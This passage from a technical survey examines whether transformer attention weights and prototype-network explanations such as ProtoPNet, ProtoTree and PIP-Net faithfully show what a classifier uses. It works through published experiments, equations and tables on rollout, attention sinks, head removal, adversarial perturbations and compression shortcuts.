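Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *d*ₖ is the length of a key. The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds them to the vectors that entered it. A small network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds that result as well. These additions, called residual connections, carry a token's information up through the network without any attention weight, so a heat map of the weights doesn't show this information.

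In a transformer, the mixing that made heat maps of the BiLSTM misleading happens at every layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT by calculating how sensitive each internal vector was to each input token. The token at a vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of this sensitivity after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of the vectors depended more on some other token than on their own. Even so, a learned linear transformation could recover the original token from 93% of the last-layer vectors. Labelling a position in a deep layer with its word therefore has some basis, but the label leaves out most of what the vector contains.

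### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for both problems by tracing the weights back to the input. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer into one matrix *W* and mixes it equally with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for the residual connection:

*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

Multiplying these matrices from the top layer down to the first then gives each input token a share in each final vector.

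Suppose a two-layer network takes "key" and "cabinets" as input and predicts a label from the vector of an extra marker token. In the first layer, the position of "cabinets" attends only to "key", and each of the other two positions attends only to itself. Rollout therefore treats the vector at "cabinets" as half "key" and half "cabinets". In the second layer, the marker gives 0.8 of its attention weight to the position of "cabinets".

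| | Marker | "key" | "cabinets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer attention from the marker | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The same with the residual connection | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Rollout to the input tokens | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The ordinary heat map puts "cabinets" first and rollout puts "key" first.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the final layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. In the third layer, the correlations were −0.11 and 0.51. The improvement nearly vanished on DistilBERT, a compressed BERT that they used to classify film reviews. There, the final layer's correlations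 with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

Rollout makes strong assumptions. It fixes the residual connection's share at one half and ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward network in each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but restricts words such as "influence" to what rollout calculates, as distinct from how the internal vectors actually change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) adds that rollout estimates a token's contribution regardless of which class scores highest, so it cannot separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Abnar and Zuidema themselves called rollout a post-hoc method. It requires a second calculation with its own approximations, which a transparent design is supposed to make unnecessary.

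### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace found replacement weights by searching for them one text at a time. Brunner and colleagues proved that such weights must exist in a transformer for any sufficiently long text, and that they can leave a head's output unchanged.

Take one position in a text of *n* tokens. Its weights form a row *a* of *n* numbers, and the value vectors form a matrix *V* with *n* rows and *d*ᵥ columns, where *d*ᵥ is the length of a value vector. The head's output is *aV*. Adding a change *c* to the weights leaves the output alone if

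*cV* = 0.

The rank of *V*, which is the maximum number of linearly independent rows, is at most *d*ᵥ. When *n* is larger than *d*ᵥ, the changes that satisfy the equation therefore form a space of at least *n* − *d*ᵥ dimensions. The new weights must still sum to one, so the entries of *c* must sum to zero, which removes at most one dimension. The weights must also stay non-negative, and a small enough step in any remaining direction keeps them so because softmax never produces an exact zero.

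In BERT, *d*ᵥ is 64. For a text of 512 tokens, the 512 attention weights must sum to one, so they can vary in 511 dimensions. The output depends on at most 64 of these, so the weights can change in at least 447 dimensions without affecting it.

In the "what a waste" example, the two sets of weights gave different averages of the hidden states, but the label predictor produced the same output from both. Here the head's own output is identical, so the later parts of the network receive the same input from the head whichever set it uses.

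Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect, and called the remainder effective attention. It was identical to raw attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the two diverged as texts grew longer. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's middle layers put heavy weight on the token that separates sentences, but this peak disappeared in effective attention. Effective attention can be negative, so its values cannot be interpreted as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another correction, "efficient" attention, which keeps the weights a probability distribution.

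In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) replied that the proof shows that the alternative weights give the right average, but not that the head could compute them from its queries and keys. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights replaced by hand. The table of all *n* × *n* scores is a product of queries and keys, so its rank is at most *d*ₖ, which is also 64 in a standard transformer. The scores needed to produce the alternative weights are the logarithms of those weights, plus an arbitrary constant for each row. If the table of these scores has a rank above 64 whatever the constants, the head cannot produce those weights.

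Researchers trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB film reviews. They took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative tables of attention weights for each one. Every table needed a rank higher than 64, so the attention head could not have produced any of them.

This weakens the original proof but does not show that the weights are unique. Random sampling would miss low-rank tables even if there were infinitely many, just as four random points in a room rarely lie on one plane. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that alternatives within the rank limit exist for the raw scores before softmax, and they still described attention weights as prone to be non-unique and unfit for interpretation.

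Bhardwaj and colleagues suggested two remedies. Shorter keys restrict the possible weights further, and on IMDB, cutting the key length from 64 to 1 raised accuracy from 0.803 to 0.884. Longer value vectors remove the free directions altogether. With 512 numbers per value vector, the weights were unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens, and accuracy was 0.877 with keys of length 64. Since keys of length 1 were enough, these tasks may not need much from attention, and the researchers suspected that harder tasks would need longer keys. Even unique weights would still apply to mixed vectors, which is another obstacle to interpreting them.

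### Removing heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied whether an attention head matters at all, rather than what its weights mean. They set the output of one head at a time to zero in a trained English-to-French translation model and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The intact model scored 36.05. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence, only 8 changed the score significantly when removed, and removing 4 of those improved it.

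Michel and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively, starting with those to which the loss was least sensitive. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply when they removed more. The translation model depended much more on the heads that connect the French output to the English input. When they kept only the best of these heads in the last layer, the model's score fell by more than 13 points.

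In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used a training penalty to switch off heads in an English-to-Russian model. Removing 38 of the 48 heads that read the source sentence lowered performance by only 0.15 BLEU. The last heads removed were specialised, often with roles that a linguist would recognise. This supports the interpretation of some heads, but it also means that most heat maps from such a model describe heads it can do without.

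*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) is a narrative review of this line of work, without new experiments. Kadem and Zheng argue that removing or altering heads gives stronger evidence than looking at their weights, but they also explain why the results can mislead. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant even though removing both would do serious damage. Later layers may also compensate for a missing head. Setting a head's output to zero can put the network in a state it never encountered in training, so some researchers use the head's average output instead. Kadem and Zheng report that selective interventions on heads have suppressed toxic outputs, which suggests that some heads have effects specific enough to be useful.

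Removing an attention head tests the whole head, including its value vectors. If performance drops sharply, the network relied on the head's output, but the heat map could still be a poor indication of which words contributed to that output.

### Attention sinks

Many attention heads put most of their weight on a token with almost no content. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the finding by Xiao and colleagues, who in 2023 called such tokens attention sinks. Language models give a large share of their attention, sometimes 20% to 50%, to the first token of a text, even when it only marks the beginning. The usual explanation is that softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, so the head must still put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, that weight adds almost nothing to the head's output.

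The first token suits this purpose because most language models let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Every position can therefore attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains. Translation models can have a sink at the end of the source sentence instead. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in NLLB-200, a model for 200 languages, the marker that ends the source sentence typically receives about 83% of the attention from the translation being written, while the words that carry the content share about 12%.

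Sinks make it hard to draw heat maps without misleading readers. If a map showed only the content words and rescaled their weights, a word with 6% of the attention would appear to have half of it, and a nearly idle head would look sharply focused. Hiding the sink may also hide something the model uses. According to recent analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink in models that process images and text contains global information that affects the output. Sinks may also be beneficial, because they slow the mixing of information between tokens.

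Changing the architecture has had mixed results. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds, in a simplified theoretical model, that variants of softmax reduce the weight idle heads put on irrelevant tokens and that the heads become more specialised. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also examines the unusually large internal values that often accompany sinks. It reports that a published modification cut the largest of these values from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 0.297 of the attention. It also describes a model that gave less weight to its first token but used the rest of its context less evenly, so a low sink weight does not guarantee that the remaining weights are informative.

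### Moving attention and watching the output

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights on function tokens while language models were running. Function tokens are their term for articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. Earlier research had suggested that these tokens collect context and pass it on. If attention weights measure how much a token contributes, giving function tokens more weight should help a model use its context.

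Dangal and Shakya added a constant δ of up to 2 to the score of every function token before softmax, in all heads and layers. To check that this moved attention, they measured the average weight on function tokens at a distance of five tokens. It rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, two small models from Meta. They describe this as a 16–24% increase in attention mass, but the increase is relative to a small average, so far less than 16% of all attention moved.

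| Model | Parameters | Effect on use of context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | No significant improvement at any distance |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | No significant improvement at any distance |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | Up to 2.82 points better at short distances, up to 1.53 worse at long ones |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | Up to 5.03 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not control it, and that function tokens matter because of what their internal vectors contain. In a separate experiment, they found that inserting commas at clause boundaries disturbed GPT-2's later predictions less than inserting random content words did. They reason that inserting a comma adds a vector to the computation, while increasing the attention weight on an existing comma does not. However, they inserted the content words at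 random positions, so position may explain part of the difference.

The redistribution test is a better design than a correlation, but this version of it is weak. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at distance five, while the lack of improvement matters most at distances of 40 to 90, where a sink may have absorbed the change. The LLaMA models had only two runs each, and the larger model's performance fell most at the smallest δ they tried, 0.1, which looks more like noise than a response to the intervention. Pushing every head in the same direction is also crude, because it could fail to help even if particular heads depended heavily on their weights.

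Dangal and Shakya's second argument doesn't follow from their numbers. They measured how fast attention falls with distance and how often each model could retrieve a name from earlier in the text. Between distances of five and 80 tokens, attention fell by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and by 82% in OPT-1.3B. LLaMA ranked the right name above three distractors in 58.5% of trials, and OPT did so in 84.0%. The model whose attention fell further also retrieved less, yet they call this the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict. Two models are too few to establish that the steeper fall caused the worse retrieval, but the results don't refute it.

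### Training attention to be local

If ordinary attention is hard to read, developers could train it to be more readable. Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, does this without adding a layer of named concepts. He divides each text into blocks of 2 to 10 tokens, with boundaries where neighbouring tokens have dissimilar vectors, and adds a penalty for attention between blocks:

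*L* = *L*(language) + λ Σ αᵢⱼ · *d*(block of *i*, block of *j*)

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the next token. In the second term, *d* is zero within a block and grows with the distance between blocks. In his preferred version, the strength λ rises with the fifth power of the layer's depth, so it is almost zero in the first half of the network and reaches 1 in the last layer.

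Diederich trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on the text of one book, five times per setting. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.57 to 7.87. He argues that with this training the attention patterns are the mechanism itself, with "no gap between explanation and mechanism".

This is true in the sense that the weights enter the computation, but that holds for every transformer, including the one he used as a baseline. The penalty changes where the weights fall but doesn't remove the other obstacles. The early layers mix tokens freely before the text reaches the penalised layers, so a weight that stays within a block may still bring in information from anywhere earlier in the text. The residual connections also still carry information that the heat map doesn't show.

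The training did not make attention very local either. Diederich's fidelity score, the share of attention that follows the block structure, was 0.119 in the baseline and 0.194 in the preferred model. He regards the low score as useful flexibility, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that the method guarantees block-structured attention. In his example sentence, fidelity was 0.62 in the first layer, which had no penalty, and 0.31 in the last layer, which had the full penalty.

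The example begins with "The neural network" and ends with "safety alert." In the last layer, 58.4% of the final full stop's attention went to the opening block. Diederich takes this to mean that the model based its "safety decision" mainly on the subject of the sentence. But the opening block includes the first token, and Dangal and Shakya found an attention sink at the first position in GPT-2, among other models. Much of the 58.4% may therefore be surplus attention that the heads placed there by default.

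Diederich also tried the full penalty in all 12 layers, which limits the early mixing as well. Fidelity rose to 0.509, so about half of the model's attention still crossed the blocks, and perplexity rose to 9.27, which means the model predicted text noticeably worse. He acknowledges that his measures do not assess interpretability directly and that people would have to evaluate the maps. Even if the training had worked better, a readable map would need independent checks, because developers can also train a model so that its attention maps do not show a feature it uses.

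## ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that compares image patches with prototypes

An attention map shows which parts of an input a network uses, but not what it detects there. Designers of prototype networks try to supply this missing information with explanations of the form "this looks like that". ProtoPNet, by Chen and colleagues, popularized this design for photographs. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed the networks that followed and found 53 papers at leading venues, 42 of them on images.

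### An earlier network with whole images as prototypes

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) used prototypes to classify handwritten digits. Two of those colleagues, Rudin and Chen, later worked on ProtoPNet. The network contains an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses each 784-pixel image into 40 numbers and whose decoder turns 40 numbers back into an image. Each of the 15 prototypes is also a list of 40 numbers, so the decoder can draw it. To classify a digit, the network computes the squared distance from the digit's 40 numbers to each prototype, then predicts the label from weighted sums of these distances.

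The training loss has four terms:

*L* = *E* + λ*R* + λ₁*R*₁ + λ₂*R*₂

*E* measures classification errors and *R* measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the training images. *R*₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training image, and *R*₂ is the average squared distance from each training image to the nearest prototype. Without *R*₁, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. Without *R*₂, some decoded prototypes were nearly alike, and the prototypes covered the data poorly.

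The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar complexity. On a second task, identifying the angle of a computer-drawn car, the network was 93.5% accurate and the ordinary one 94.2%, a difference of one image in a test set of 154.

The network was accurate, but its explanations were less clear. The label predictor usually gives a prototype its most negative weight for the digit that the prototype resembles. Distance from the prototype therefore lowers that digit's score, and the correct digit scores highest because the other scores fall further. One prototype looked like a 2, but its most negative weights were for 7 and 8. Li and colleagues claimed only that a user could "partially trace the path of classification". The decoder was a larger obstacle because, according to Chen and colleagues, it failed to produce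 realistic prototypes for natural photographs.

### From a photograph to a class score

ProtoPNet's prototypes represent parts of images, and it has no decoder. Chen and colleagues trained it on Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a dataset of 200 species, using only the species labels.

The encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and keeps the results in their spatial arrangement. It turns a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square and holds a vector *z* of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype *p* is a vector of the same length. Each species has 10 prototypes, for a total of 2,000.

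For every prototype, the network computes the squared distance to each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity:

*d*² = ‖*z* − *p*‖²

*s* = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

The similarity falls towards zero as the distance grows, and the small constant ε keeps it finite when the distance is zero. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so a prototype counts as present if it matches any one place in the photograph. The label predictor then multiplies the 2,000 remaining numbers by its weights and adds them up for each species:

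score of species *k* = Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ*s*ⱼ

Finally, softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the bird's head had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype from its own species and 1.447 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

The invented finches from earlier can illustrate the whole calculation. Suppose each species has two prototypes, and the photograph again shows a harbour finch with its eye in shadow. Let ε be 0.0001. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other.

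| Prototype | Smallest *d*² in the grid | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour finch, yellow bill | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Harbour finch, white eye-ring | 1 | 0.69 |
| Hill finch, grey bill | 1 | 0.69 |
| Hill finch, plain eye | 0.5 | 1.10 |

The harbour finch scores 2.40 + 0.69 = 3.09 and the hill finch scores 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79. Softmax gives the harbour finch a probability of 79%. The explanation would show the bill next to the training patch it matched, with the 2.40 points that the match added to the score.

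The logarithm gives very close matches much higher scores. With this ε, an exact match scores 9.21, about as much as thirteen prototypes at a squared distance of 1 combined. One prototype can therefore determine a classification almost alone, although the printed explanation lists all ten.

### Training in three stages

In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. The loss is

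*L* = classification error + λ₁Clst + λ₂Sep

Clst = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min *d*² between image *i* and the prototypes of its own species

Sep = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ min *d*² between image *i* and the prototypes of all other species

Each minimum runs over all the image's cells and the prototypes. The cluster term, Clst, pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of the right species. The separation term, Sep, has a minus sign, so reducing it pushes every patch away from the prototypes of the wrong species.

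The label predictor stays fixed during this stage. Its weights are 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other species, so a patch that resembles the wrong species' prototype lowers the correct species' score. With these weights, the two finches would score 2.19 and 0.25.

At this point a prototype is still only a list of numbers that no photograph need have produced. The second stage, called projection, replaces each one with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species:

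*p*ⱼ ← the *z* closest to *p*ⱼ among all patches of that species

ProtoPNet needs no decoder to display a prototype. The software enlarges the 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the source photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity.

In the third stage, the encoder and prototypes stay fixed and only the label predictor's weights change. The loss adds a penalty on the size of every weight between a prototype and a species other than its own, which pushes those weights from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues added this penalty to avoid explanations by elimination, such as "it is a wren because it doesn't look like a sparrow". The penalty discourages negative weights but doesn't rule them out, although Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's weights as constrained to be positive. The three stages can repeat several times. *OPAL*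 (2026), a design in the same tradition, needs only one stage.

### What the projection theorem guarantees

Projection changes the prototypes after the encoder has adapted to them, so it could make the classifier less accurate. Chen and colleagues proved that under certain conditions projection cannot change a correct prediction.

The theorem applies to an image that the network classified correctly before projection and in which each prototype has the same nearest patch before and after. Every species must have the same number of prototypes, *m*, with weights of 1 to their own species and 0 to the rest. The prototypes must also move very little. For some number δ between 0 and 1, a prototype of the correct species may move by at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times its distance from the nearest patch, and that distance may be at most √(1 − δ). Prototypes of the other species have a slightly tighter limit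 on movement.

If all this holds, the correct species' score can fall by at most

Δ = *m* log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and no other species' score can rise by more than Δ. A lead of at least 2Δ over the runner-up is therefore safe.

These conditions are demanding. With δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct species may move by only 22% of its distance from the patch. Whatever δ is, every prototype of the correct species must lie at a distance below 1 from some patch, and the finch with its eye in shadow fails that condition. With 10 prototypes per species, the required lead, 2Δ, is always more than 13.8, so the network must have assigned the correct species about a million times the probability of the runner-up. The first projection also takes place while the weights to other species are still −0.5, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

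The theorem doesn't establish that projection is harmless for images outside these limits, though it may well be for many of them. A later network, ProtoTree, provides better evidence. Its prototypes ended training an average of 0.002 from a real patch, and projection left accuracy at 82.2%. Both the theorem and this result concern accuracy, not whether a prototype means anything to a person.

### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

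Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six existing image networks and compared each version with the ordinary network, trained on the same photographs. The table gives the percentage of test birds classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
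| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

The prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 points. The losses are small, but they show some trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, whereas Rudin, using tabular data, argued that there was none. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but the combined explanation draws on 6,000 prototypes.

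All these figures are for photographs cropped to the bird with boxes supplied in the dataset. On full photographs, three of the networks reached 72.7% to 75.7% accuracy and their combination reached 80.8%, while the best competing network in the comparison reached 86.5%. A re-evaluation, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), reports accuracies 5–10% below the published ones, but attributes the gap to changes in its own set-up.

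### ProtoTree

Following one ProtoPNet prediction in full means checking 2,000 similarities. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, thought this was too many and arranged the prototypes in a decision tree. At each branching point, the network finds the image patch closest to that point's prototype, at distance *d*. It gives the right branch ("present") a weight of exp(−*d*) and the left branch ("absent") the rest. The right branch gets 90% of the weight at a distance of 0.1 and 37% at a distance of 1. Each leaf holds a set of species probabilities, and the output is their average, weighted by the product of the branch weights on the path to each leaf. Species can share prototypes because the tree also uses a prototype's absence to classify the image.

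After training, Nauta and colleagues removed branches whose leaves hardly distinguished between species, leaving about 202 prototypes for CUB. They could then follow only the most probable path, which involved 8.3 prototypes on average and gave the same answer as the full calculation for 99.9% of test images. Accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but their encoder was larger and had been pretrained on photographs of plants and animals. On a dataset of car models, without that pretraining advantage, the gap shrank to half a point (86.6% and 86.1%). The tree also made some flaws visible, such as a branch that separated grey catbirds from black terns by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water behind them.

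### PIP-Net

A short explanation can still be confusing. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) give the example of cartoons in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A network limited to few prototypes could learn one prototype that responds to both. It would classify every picture correctly, but people would not understand why it treats a dog and a sun as similar. Nauta and colleagues attribute this problem to the training losses used in earlier work, which draw together images of the same class whether or not their parts look alike.

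PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes first, without class labels. The encoder assigns each patch a set of shares, one per prototype, that sum to one. During training it receives two altered copies of each image, which a person would still consider similar, and the loss for a patch is

−log(*z*′ · *z*″)

where *z*′ and *z*″ are the shares in the two copies. This loss is zero only if both copies assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. If both split it evenly between two prototypes, the loss is 0.69. A second term stops the encoder from assigning everything to one prototype, by requiring each to appear somewhere in every batch of images. Neither term directly prevents a sun and a dog from sharing a prototype, so whether the method works is a matter for measurement.

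The label predictor takes each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image and adds these up with weights that cannot be negative. As *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) explains, this means a prototype can only add evidence for a class. Training also drives most weights to zero. If no relevant prototype is present, every class scores near zero and PIP-Net can decline to answer, whereas ProtoPNet's probabilities always sum to one. A version trained on cats and dogs, with thresholds set to accept 95% of pet photographs, wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

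To measure whether each prototype had a consistent meaning, Nauta and colleagues took the 10 test patches that matched it best and counted how many contained the same annotated body part. They called this measure purity.

| Network (encoder) | Accuracy on CUB (%) | Prototypes in total | Prototypes per prediction | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (ResNet) | 79.2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
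| ProtoTree (ResNet) | 82.2 | 202 | 8.3 | 0.14 |
| PIP-Net (ResNet) | 82.0 | 731 | 12 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 84.3 | 495 | 10 | 0.93 |

ProtoTree's low purity fits the sun-and-dog problem, since a prototype near the top of the tree has to divide dozens of species into two groups. PIP-Net's training does help, but less than the last row suggests, because much of the gain there came with the newer ConvNeXt encoder. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* also ranks PIP-Net as the most interpretable network it tested, but reports that consistency drops notably when more than the 10 best patches are counted. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users still frequently find PIP-Net prototypes with no clear meaning.

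### What the architecture guarantees and what it assumes

ProtoPNet's label predictor receives only the 2,000 similarities, so the score of each species is a weighted sum of them, which anyone with the list could recompute by hand. A similarity shown in an explanation, such as 6.499 for a woodpecker's head, is one of the numbers used in that sum. Each prototype is exactly the vector of a patch from a real training photograph.

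Saying that one patch "looks like" another also assumes that vectors close together in latent space come from patches that look alike to people, but nothing in the loss compares the patches' appearance. Any patch that recurs in photographs of one species can satisfy the cluster term, including a patch of water. Chen and colleagues inspected the nearest patches and reported that they generally showed the same thing. They could also automatically remove prototypes whose nearest patches came from several species, and these prototypes were usually background. But if only harbour finches appear beside water, a water prototype would not be removed. The purity of 0.46 is less encouraging than their inspection, although the test is strict, because a patch counts as showing a wing only if it contains the wing's annotated centre.

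The rectangle drawn on the photograph also depends on the assumption that each grid cell describes the pixels directly beneath it. Every convolutional layer mixes in information from neighbouring positions, so after many layers a cell's vector may depend on pixels far outside its 32 × 32 square. Heat maps over words have the same problem. Stretching the 7 × 7 map over the image does not undo this mixing, and Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the resulting heat maps are misleading.

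## Whether prototypes show what the classifier responds to

Researchers alter photographs and record how ProtoPNet's similarity scores change. They do this to find out whether its matches look right to people and whether its boxes mark the right pixels.

### Similar vectors and similar patches

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that prototype explanations make sense only if a network treats two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They trained ProtoPNets with three different encoders on CUB and looked for cases where the network treated patches as similar but a person would not, and the reverse.

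In their first experiment, the researchers took a photograph that the network classified correctly and in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head. They then searched for a change to the pixels that would raise this prototype's similarity somewhere else, such as the stomach, and lower it at the head. They limited the change in each pixel value to 8 on a scale of 255, too little for people to notice. In their examples, the head prototype then matched the stomach, and the network still named the right species.

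To measure how often this works, they drew 200 correctly classified test photographs and tried to move the five best-matching prototypes for each. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one of the five moved. They also tried a remedy, adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that already contain noise designed to mislead it.

| Encoder | Training | Accuracy on normal photographs (%) | Photographs with a movable prototype (%) |
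|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8 | 27.0 |

The remedy helps, but few developers would give up 20 points of accuracy for it. However, cameras don't produce this kind of noise, most image networks are vulnerable to it, and Hoffmann and colleagues themselves called the result "not overly surprising". It mainly shows that the explanation can become absurd while the classification stays correct, so a correct species name is no evidence that the explanation makes sense.

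The second experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression instead of adversarial noise. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved those species' photographs at 20% quality, which leaves slight distortions. A similar difference could arise by accident if a dataset combined photographs from two sources. After training, they compared compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs. The versions look almost identical to people, but in their examples, removing the compression sharply lowered the similarity of the best-matching prototype, and other prototypes took its place.

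The last two columns show the networks after a remedy that gave every training image, regardless of species, a 50% chance of being compressed.

| Encoder | Compressed as in training: accuracy (%) | Original photographs: accuracy (%) | With remedy, compressed (%) | With remedy, original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

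The two test sets differ only in the 100 species whose photographs were compressed, so the entire loss of accuracy comes from those species. If they supply half of the test photographs, accuracy on them fell by between 63 and 72 percentage points. The networks had learned to use the compression distortions to tell species apart, but their explanations still showed one bird's head next to another.

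An ordinary network would probably have picked up the same shortcut, so the fault lies partly in the data. But people want explanations largely to find such faults, and these explanations did not reveal this one. The remedy made the similarities much less erratic, though not fully stable, and it requires developers to know about the distortion in advance.

Prototypes can expose a shortcut that is visible. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net for skin lesions that learned prototypes of coloured patches that appeared only in images of benign lesions. They also describe ProtoPDebug, a framework in which users flag misleading prototypes and the network then trains to avoid them. Compression is harder to catch because it affects the whole photograph and leaves nothing obvious inside a prototype's box.

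### Colour, shape or texture

The yellow bill of the invented harbour finch might match a similar-looking prototype because of its colour, its shape or its texture.

Nauta and colleagues developed a way to find out which properties of an image a prototype match depends on. According to Elhadri and colleagues, the method changes one property, such as colour, and checks whether the prototype still matches. The finch's bill had a similarity of 2.40. If removing the colour lowered it to 0.70 and smoothing the texture lowered it only to 2.30, the explanation could add that the match depended mainly on colour.

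Elhadri and colleagues prefer changing the image to asking a vision-language model to describe the match, because a caption would only show what the second model detects in the patch, while changing the image measures the first network's own scores. But the test is a post-hoc addition, and the JPEG experiment suggests interpreting its results with some care. Recolouring a photograph may also introduce unfamiliar patterns, which could lower the similarity instead of the missing colour.

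LucidPPN, a later prototype network, processes colour in one branch and shape and texture in another, but it does not separate shape from texture. This design also reduces accuracy somewhat, at least in the comparison published in *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026). With the same ConvNeXt encoder, LucidPPN classified 81.5% of CUB birds correctly and PIP-Net 84.3%.

### How much of the photograph affects one grid cell

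A 3 × 3 filter in a convolutional network combines nine neighbouring positions. A second layer of such filters combines nine outputs of the first, so each of its outputs depends on a 5 × 5 square of pixels, and a third layer extends this to 7 × 7. The receptive field of an internal vector is the part of the image that can affect it.

The receptive field grows much faster once the network has shrunk the image to a coarse grid. Neighbouring cells in ProtoPNet's 7 × 7 grid are 32 pixels apart, so one more layer of 3 × 3 filters would widen the receptive field by 64 pixels. Carmichael and colleagues calculated the share of the image that an average cell can depend on. It was 100% for most of the encoders used in prototype networks, and the lowest figure was 70%, for VGG-19. The software nevertheless draws the box around only the top 5% of pixels.

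They also point out that a cell's location in the grid need not correspond to a location in the photograph. If the encoder swapped the grid's rows and columns, every score and the final output would stay the same, because ProtoPNet takes each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the grid. A match in the top right corner of the photograph would then appear in the bottom left. Trained encoders are unlikely to do anything this extreme, but the method of drawing boxes would not detect it if they did. The smooth enlargement adds to the false impression of precision by turning 49 numbers into a heat map of about 50,000 pixels.

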